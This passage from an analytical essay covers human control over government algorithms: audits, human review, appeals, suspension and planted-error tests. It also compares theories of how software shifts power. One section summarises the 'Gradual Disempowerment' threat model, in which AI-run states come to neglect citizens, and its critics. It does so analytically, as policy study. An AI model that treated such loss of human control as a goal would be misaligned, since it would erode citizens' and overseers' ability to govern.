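Auditors can look for faults that citizens and front-line staff cannot see. In Catalonia, for example, an audit found that the prison service's software used a different cut-off from the one in its documentation. An audit can therefore restore some of managers' ability to see what a system does, but they still have to correct the faults.

The Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, regularly audits government algorithms. *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested"), its 2022 report, examined nine of them, and only three met all the office's basic requirements. The office recommended that agencies check for bias continually, both when designing an algorithm and when using it.

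More recently, the Algemene Rekenkamer examined iTrechter, a system that Dutch police use to apply profiles to data. Its *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) ("List of questions and answers") reports that the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. For about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. They had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a seemingly neutral characteristic singles out a particular group. The police did give every profile a clear purpose and had a public prosecutor review the reasons for it. But a prosecutor could approve individual profiles even though the police had not addressed a risk that affected the whole system.

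The main weakness of these audits is that they cover so few algorithms. The audit office examines three in its yearly review of government spending and management, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). At that rate, it would need more than 300 years to examine the 1,000 in the register. It can choose the riskiest, and other auditors can examine more, but most systems will go for years without an outside inspection. The audit office also can't order a minister to fix anything, and leaves parliament to press the minister about progress.

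Auditors need access to suppliers' systems too. The organisations Nouws followed drew up contract terms that oblige suppliers to provide mostly technical information for an audit. Several public bodies have adopted them. Nouws thinks the terms require too little information about quality and treat the supplier as if it provided only technology, when its choices can also shape policy.

### Human review

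Human review is meant to restore control over individual decisions, but Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks it often makes matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others require meaningful human involvement.

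All these policies assume that people can spot and correct the software's mistakes. Green argues that the research mostly contradicts this. People find it hard to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and their corrections can introduce new errors or biases. A legal requirement for human oversight then gives false reassurance. An agency can defend a tool too unreliable to use on its own by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

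Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. An agency that planned to rely on caseworkers to catch errors would need a study in which caseworkers caught them. The public and its elected representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if they approved it.

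The best reply to Green is that trained reviewers with independent evidence do catch some errors, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. Green's pessimism therefore applies less to some offices than to others. But those workers also missed many mistakes, and the county learned how well they handled wrong scores only because the software happened to break. Green's proposal would have required the county to find this out before using the software on real calls.

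His proposal could delay a useful system for years, and officials may behave differently in a study than they do with a full caseload. The proposal could also protect bad manual procedures, since nobody asks caseworkers to prove that they decide accurately. An agency could address much of this by starting with a small trial and testing its existing procedure in the same way. That would still be far more demanding than most current rules, which an agency can satisfy by putting a person at the end of the process.

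### Appeals that reach the cause

An accessible appeal lets a citizen correct the decision in her own case, but it usually leaves the software as it was.

Van Eck and colleagues report that when several agencies share data, even a citizen who wins a challenge may not get a full remedy, because the correction does not always reach decisions other agencies have already made. They want agencies to record where each piece of data came from and when, let citizens challenge it at the source, and design systems that can correct past decisions. They also suggest that the National Ombudsman, whose advice agencies can currently ignore, could make binding recommendations about automated decisions.

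The staff who handle objections need to know what the software did. The organisations in Nouws's study wrote them instructions on what information to ask for and where to find it, but these had less effect than hoped. Nouws concludes that flaws in a whole system are hard to identify through procedures built around individuals.

An agency could make appeals more useful by recording which rule each successful one concerned. Twelve successful appeals in a month may look unimportant in an office that decides 20,000 claims. If nine of the twelve involved the same rule about shared flats, a manager would have good reason to examine it. Someone would also need the authority to correct the rule and reopen the claims of people who had not appealed.

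### The power and staff to suspend a system

Suspending a system stops a fault from harming more people while programmers repair it. Managers in Michigan were able to end automatic fraud findings, but Denmark's debt collectors spent years rebuilding what they lost when they switched off EFI. An agency therefore gains little from the power to suspend a system unless it can do the work another way.

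Few safeguards deal with this directly. Canada's directive requires a contingency plan for its two highest impact levels, and the EU's AI Act will require that overseers can stop high-risk systems. Van Eck and colleagues proposed an independent authority to supervise automated decisions, but did not suggest giving it the power to switch a system off. Without that power, an authority that finds a serious fault has to persuade the managers who depend on the software to switch it off.

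That may be difficult. NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), a response by Dutch public service bodies to a study of their risk-selection tools, calls using them essential but says they require care. An agency that thinks it cannot work without a tool will hesitate to suspend it, even for good reasons, so it has more reason to find out in advance how long it could manage without the tool.

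### A test with planted errors

Any agency could test its own control by planting errors, much as airports already do. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fictitious weapon to the image of a real bag, and managers record whether the screener notices.

A housing benefit office might invent 2,000 claims, put one known error in each of 200 of them, and mix them with ordinary work over three months. Staff would know that the test was taking place but not which claims were invented. A small team would make sure that no real money or letters went out, and managers would promise not to use the results to punish individuals. The results might look like this:

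| Planted error | Number | Caught before payment | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage recorded in the wrong month | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Document missing from the file | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Software applies the wrong rule | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| **Total** | 200 | 90 | **45%** |

The overall figure of 45 percent would be the least useful result. Caseworkers in this office are good at spotting misplaced wages but almost never notice a wrong rule, so more review by caseworkers would help little with the rules, and the agency should have lawyers check them instead. It could also give the same invented claims to caseworkers without the software to see whether the old procedure was any better.

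The office also has to count false alarms. Suppose staff wrongly changed 90 of the 1,800 correct claims in the test, or 5 percent. At that rate, false alarms can outnumber corrections when errors are rare. If only one real claim in a hundred contains an error, rather than one in ten as in the test, staff would correct 45 of the 100 errors in 10,000 claims and wrongly change 495 correct claims.

The agency should also measure how long it takes to correct each type of error. To do this safely, it could plant a wrong rule in a copy of the system and ask staff to handle it as they would a real fault. It would record when someone first noticed the error, when programmers fixed it and when every affected claimant would have received the right amount. Colorado took 22 months to correct its rule on cancer patients after a newspaper reported the problem. An agency that needs more than a few weeks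 in a rehearsal should find out who is delaying the repair.

People can plant only errors that they have thought of, so real faults, successful appeals and outside complaints should supply new ones. Staff may also be more alert when they expect a test. Planting a few errors every month would reduce this problem, because nobody can stay especially alert all year.

Finally, the agency should rehearse suspending the software's calculation. A named manager would switch it off in one district for a day. Staff would pay existing claimants the same amount as last month, correct any differences later, and decide new claims by hand. If 120 new claims arrived each day and staff could decide only 30, the backlog would grow by 900 in ten working days. From the rehearsal, the manager could estimate how long the office could keep the calculation off and how many more trained people it would need to keep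 it off longer.

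## Has control been lost to software or moved to other people?

Suppose a city's benefit software counts a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income. A caseworker notices the mistake, and her manager agrees that it is costing claimants money. Scholars have offered four accounts of how software affects power inside government, and each implies something different about who could get the rule changed.

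### Managers with less to manage

Bullock, Huang and colleagues (2022) draw on Weber and Simon in *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* to argue that AI narrows the range of tasks for human officials, weakens managers' control and changes the organisation's structure.

In *Essays on Technology, Innovation, and Government* (2024), Kim describes an organisation as dividing work among specialists, passing authority down a hierarchy and relying on managers to coordinate the result. Conventional tools fitted this arrangement because people kept control of them. AI can make some decisions itself, so managers have to coordinate software as well as people. Kim had also developed this reasoning with Bullock and Huang in *Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control* (2022).

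Managers lose control only if their usual methods also work less well on software than on staff, which is often true. The manager can ask a caseworker why she counted the redundancy payment every month and have her stop that same afternoon. To change the software, the manager may have to write a specification, find the money and wait for a supplier. But once changed, the software applies the correction to every claim, whereas some caseworkers might go on making the old mistake for months. A manager with good in-house programmers could therefore have more control than her predecessor did.

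Bullock and colleagues think public organisations can keep using AI while preserving and reasserting human control, if they understand how AI affects hierarchy, specialisation and human judgement.

### Computers for whoever is in charge

The reinforcement view is much older. James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer developed it from research on computers in American local government in the 1970s and published it in *Computers and Politics* (1982).

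They argue that because computers are expensive, the people who control the budget decide what to buy, which data to collect and whose reports to produce first. Those people tend to choose what serves their own interests. Computers therefore strengthen whichever group was already dominant, which might be the mayor's office in one city and the heads of large departments in another. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether computers centralise power in general.

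In the redundancy example, the finance director could probably get the rule changed, but the mistake saves him money. The caseworker could not, and perhaps never could have. If the software had made the opposite mistake and ignored redundancy payments altogether, then under the reinforcement view we would expect it to be fixed by April.

This explains Robodebt well, since ministers who wanted savings kept a method that produced them. It explains Denmark's debt collection system less well. The Danish tax ministry had the authority, the budget and a strong reason to collect its money, but its software left it unable to collect many debts for years. A defender could answer that the view is about which group gains relative to others, not whether the winners will buy software that works. Even so, the Danish case shows that powerful people can lose effective control of something they badly want.

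### More bureaucracy instead of less

*Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* (2022), by Newman and colleagues, observes that data from many countries show no sign of computers doing away with bureaucracy, despite frequent predictions that they would. It explains this through Weber, who pictured administration as a machine. If a bureaucracy already works by applying general rules impersonally, a technology that applies rules faster and more consistently will strengthen it. Muellerleile and Robertson, in *Digital Weberianism*, likewise find strong traces of Weber's bureaucratic office in digital administration, where others see a radical break.

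On this account, the redundancy rule would change much as a rule in a paper manual did. Somebody would file a request, a committee would consider it, and a senior official would sign it. The process might be slow, but the software would not be the main reason.

*What's old is new*, a chapter on AI and bureaucracy, sees a much stronger continuity between the two. It argues that AI "perfects bureaucracy" and deepens society's commitment to it, and so doubts that regulation could bring AI under meaningful human control. It is equally doubtful about democratic control, because mass democracy itself depends on bureaucracy. But if bureaucracy and AI are so alike, the long history of parliaments and courts correcting bureaucracies should be some reason for hope. For example, Johnson's appeal over Universal Credit changed a rule that suited the software.

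Bureaucracy and AI also differ in how easily officials can understand and correct them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* describes both as relying on "coarse-grainings", simplified representations that leave out most of a complex world. A benefit form reduces a family to a few boxes, and a language model reduces a huge body of text to statistical patterns. An official can read the form and ask for another box, but some of the patterns inside a model may not match any human concept. Training a model to do well on average also means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model may not signal when it encounters one. So the continuity argument is more convincing for software that applies written rules than for language models.

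### Freedom from an official's moods

In the fourth account, the loss of discretion is welcome. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022), as summarised by Mökander and Schroeder, argues that automating the work of street-level officials can promote freedom and equality. When an official has discretion over a claim, the claimant depends on another person's arbitrary will. Automation removes that discretion, and with it some of the social hierarchy between official and claimant. People who value the rule of law should therefore support rule by automation for the same reasons.

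At the old Dutch student grants office, a student could lose money for arriving by car, which shows why taking discretion away from caseworkers is attractive. The drawback is that the software's designers then gain discretion of their own, as Bovens and Zouridis argued. But a designer who decides how to count redundancy payments does not know who will lose by it, so he cannot easily use the rule to punish a woman who was rude to him on the phone. Even a bad rule can therefore give people some protection against personal favouritism.

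A claimant gains less from having a rule in software replace a caseworker's judgment if the software's designer can single out a group. The Dutch childcare benefit model used nationality as an input, which did harm without any official needing to dislike a particular parent. If the claimant cannot find out what the rule is, she depends on a decision by someone she will never meet instead of on a caseworker she could at least talk to.

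Coglianese and Lai's case for automation depends on the software performing better than officials, which an agency can measure. Sparks and Jayaram's argument could support using software even if it made slightly more mistakes than officials, provided nobody could manipulate it to help friends or harm enemies.

### Who could change the rule

The four accounts are partly compatible, because a caseworker can lose control while a finance director gains it. But their predictions about the redundancy rule differ.

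| Account | Who could change the rule | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| AI weakens managers | Nobody in the office without outside help | Managers get faults corrected as quickly as they used to correct staff |
| Computers reinforce existing power | Whoever controlled the budget before | The agency corrects faults equally fast whoever loses money by them |
| AI strengthens bureaucracy | The same officials as before, by the same formal route | Rule changes take a very different route, or far longer, than on paper |
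| Automation frees citizens | Lawmakers, for everyone at once | Officials or designers can still favour or punish particular people |

A researcher could test the first three accounts with an agency's list of software faults. Suppose the list contains 20 rules that pay claimants too much and 20 that pay them too little. If the agency takes about three weeks to correct the rules that overpay and 14 months to correct those that underpay, its managers can clearly change the software, and the reinforcement view looks right. If both kinds take 14 months, managers seem to have lost control. To rule out the third account, the researcher would also need to know how long the agency used to take to change a paper rule.

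Time should be counted from when the agency learns of each fault. Claimants complain when they get too little but rarely when they get too much, so underpayment and overpayment faults may come to light at different speeds for reasons unrelated to power inside the agency. Colorado would have been a good place to try this, because its hundreds of wrong rules included both kinds of fault.

The fourth account needs a different test. An auditor could compare pairs of claimants who have the same circumstances but different caseworkers, before and after automation. If a fifth of the pairs used to get different amounts and now almost none do, software has removed some arbitrary power, though it might still be giving both claimants the wrong amount.

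### One screen, two effects

Researchers have also disagreed about whether technology takes discretion away from front-line officials. In *Street-level bureaucracy and e-government* (2015), Aurélien Buffat sorted earlier studies into those supporting a curtailment thesis, in which technology reduces officials' discretion, and those supporting an enablement thesis, in which it gives officials and citizens information and tools they can use for their own purposes. He thought technology was only one of several influences on discretion, so its effect would depend on the setting.

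A small design choice can decide which thesis fits. If the benefit software shows the caseworker only a monthly income of £3,000, she has no reason to question it. If the software lists the redundancy payment separately, with the date and the employer's name, she can see that it was a one-off. The second screen gives her more effective control than a paper file in which she might never have found the payment, though she still needs permission to correct the figure.

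Young, Bullock and Lecy lean towards curtailment in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), arguing that AI is speeding up the movement of discretion away from street-level officials. They call the discretion that software acquires "artificial discretion", and offer the concept to help managers decide whether and how to use AI. They therefore assume that managers still have a choice, which is slightly at odds with the later claim, which Young and Bullock share, that managers are losing control.

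Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, is wary of general answers. He argues that automation both causes and cures error, bias and inequity, so every example of harm will have a matching example of success. Legislators also struggle to define AI, because a definition broad enough to include simple older tools covers nearly everything a modern government does. Engstrom therefore expects courts to settle most disputes about government AI under existing laws.

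His most useful point is that much of the secrecy around automated government comes from the law, and that lawmakers and judges often chose it. American courts, for instance, generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to bring a case. If a model ranks a factory as low risk and nobody inspects it, a neighbour who gets ill will struggle to challenge that decision in court, just as she would if an inspector had skipped the factory on a hunch. In such cases, people had withheld control from the public before agencies used any software.

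Engstrom adds that law has never demanded full transparency from government, and that new procedures can make a cautious government even slower. Well-funded organisations may also use those procedures more than poor claimants do. This is a fair warning against adding safeguards without considering these drawbacks, but it is less help to a claimant whose existing rights don't work. Engstrom would also like scholars to stop retelling the worst cases, such as Michigan's MiDAS, and to study how a wider range of agencies choose and supervise their tools.

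### A state that needs fewer people

All these accounts concern control inside an administration. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen to citizens' control over the state as a whole if AI could do most human work.

They think states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because states and citizens depend on each other. A state needs people to pay taxes, do its work, fight its wars and mostly obey the law without being forced. This gives rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. It restrains even dictators, who need human beings to staff the police and the army, since officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

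If AI replaces this labour, the state needs its citizens less. Suppose a country raises £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stopped working in protest, the government would lose roughly £8 billion. Now suppose AI companies supply £80 billion and the population only £20 billion. The same protest would cost the government about £2 billion, and software could do the protesters' jobs.

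Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose income comes largely from sources such as oil. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use their wealth to keep the elite and the military loyal. The researchers treat this as a sign of what could happen when most revenue comes from AI.

People could lose control of the state without anyone planning it. A government adopts AI because rival countries do, because it costs less than officials, and because software does not take bribes, build a power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Elections might continue and public services might even improve, while politicians rely on AI to recommend laws and write them. Kulveit and colleagues call this milder outcome relative disempowerment. In the extreme version, the state pursues its own survival with little regard for people, who can no longer secure their basic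 needs.

They also argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could make the political problem worse. The payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram treat officials' discretion as a source of arbitrary power over citizens, while Kulveit and colleagues treat it as part of what ties the state to human interests. Both descriptions are accurate. The freedom that lets a clerk reduce a girl's grant because she can sew also lets a police officer refuse to beat a protester. A government could reasonably automate the clerk's decision and keep the officer, but only if it considers what each kind of discretion is for.

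### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the forecast leaves out politics. He argues that it extends current trends and includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and so depicts a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, which might slow, split or reverse the trend. He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

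Jedlička also thinks a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could cause political upheaval before AI is capable of it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". A bank can fail in a similar way. If enough customers believe it will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that people might notice, but think resistance would be hard because the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI would spend money to influence governments and public opinion, and decision-makers who refused to reduce human involvement would lose out to those who reduced it.

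That last step is more plausible for companies than for most public offices. Competitors can bankrupt a shop that keeps expensive staff, but a tax authority has no competitors. A country that kept human caseworkers in its benefit offices would spend more on staff, but this would be unlikely to make it lose a war. Competition between states puts much more pressure on armies and economic policy than on benefit offices. To the extent that the forecast depends on competition, it may therefore be right about defence ministries but wrong about benefit agencies. Jedlička shows that conflict is likely, but not that the people resisting would win.

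The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if human labour lost its value, a small fraction of people would still own capital and receive a large income from it. It calls the economic argument "unconvincing as stated", but says the wider idea is worth some thought. Kulveit and colleagues do allow that people might stay wealthy through capital, redistribution or a basic income while losing influence over economic decisions.

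If the objection is right, control would have moved to the owners of AI companies and other capital. A citizen without shares might notice little difference between losing influence to software and losing it to the software's owners. But the difference would matter a great deal to a legislature, which can tax owners, break up their companies or cancel their contracts.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the argument and thinks that all known ways to prevent the outcome seem horrible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, including ways to track how much influence people still have, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

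### How far older software supports the forecast

The early steps of the forecast resemble what happened in Dutch agencies. The agencies came to depend on computers without anyone planning it, and the software had no aims of its own.

Older software has also reduced what officials can achieve by refusing to cooperate. In the middle of the last decade, the Netherlands received about 11 million tax returns a year, or roughly 917,000 a month if they had arrived evenly. A month's strike would have held up all of that month's returns when officials decided every one, but only about 92,000 once computers decided 90 percent. However, a strike by the people who run the computers could now stop nearly everything, so much of the officials' bargaining power has moved to them. For the forecast to come true, AI would have to replace those people too.

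The record gives less support to the idea that human officials restrain a harmful state. The many people who took part in the Horizon prosecutions did not protect the subpostmasters. Even occasional restraint is worth having, and nobody can count the unjust orders that officials quietly ignored. But in some agencies, replacing officials would remove less protection than this idea suggests.

Older software provides almost no evidence for or against the central claim that states neglect citizens they no longer need, because every government discussed so far still depended on its people's work and taxes while it automated its offices. That dependence did not prevent serious harm. Dutch childcare benefit went mainly to working parents, and subpostmasters ran businesses that the Post Office could not do without. Courts, journalists and parliaments brought about the corrections, but these cases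 cannot show whether those institutions would have worked as well in a country that no longer needed its workers.

The oil states are a closer but imperfect comparison, because many of them had weak democratic institutions before the money arrived. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to work, so it has never faced the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. So far, automation has spread through government much as they forecast, but their main premise remains untested.

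### Feeling in control

Citizens' own sense of control is easier to study. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read a randomly assigned version of three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions.

One version described how human officials do the job now. Another described AI doing it and emphasized the benefits. Three more described the same benefits, and each added a paragraph about one risk: that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could properly see how it reached them. After each description, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

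Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control. Their average sense of lost control, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.36 points from 4.14. Reading about the risks had a much larger effect.

| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 4.50 |
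| AI, benefits and difficulty of challenging decisions | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and lack of transparency | 5.43 |

All three risk versions also reduced trust below its level in the human version, and 65.6 to 70.5 percent of their readers wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government adopts AI because it works well, uses it more widely, and then loses public support as people learn about the drawbacks.

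The comparison is not quite even, because the risk versions described problems with AI but no version described problems with human officials. A paragraph about caseworkers who play favourites, or appeals that take a year, might also have made people feel they had lost control. The study also measured reactions straight after reading, so it can't show how long they last. The smaller effect is in some ways more striking, because those participants had read only good news about AI.

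The experiment could measure only how much people felt they had lost control. The descriptions were hypothetical, and the British government worked the same way whichever one a person read. People's actual control was therefore equal in all five groups, but their sense of having lost it differed by up to 1.29 points.

People can also feel more in control than they are. A claimant with a pleasant app, quick replies and a button marked "tell us what you think" may feel in control, but she isn't if nobody can change the rule about her redundancy payment. Another claimant may hate dealing with a computer but have more control, because an official in her city corrects the rule within a week of her complaint. A government that relied on surveys could improve the first claimant's app and never discover the problem with the rule.

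The feeling may still affect who controls the software in future. If most voters come to want less AI in government, politicians will have a reason to limit it. Jedlička says the forecast leaves out this kind of resistance. However, people may not act on an answer they gave in a six-and-a-half-minute survey.
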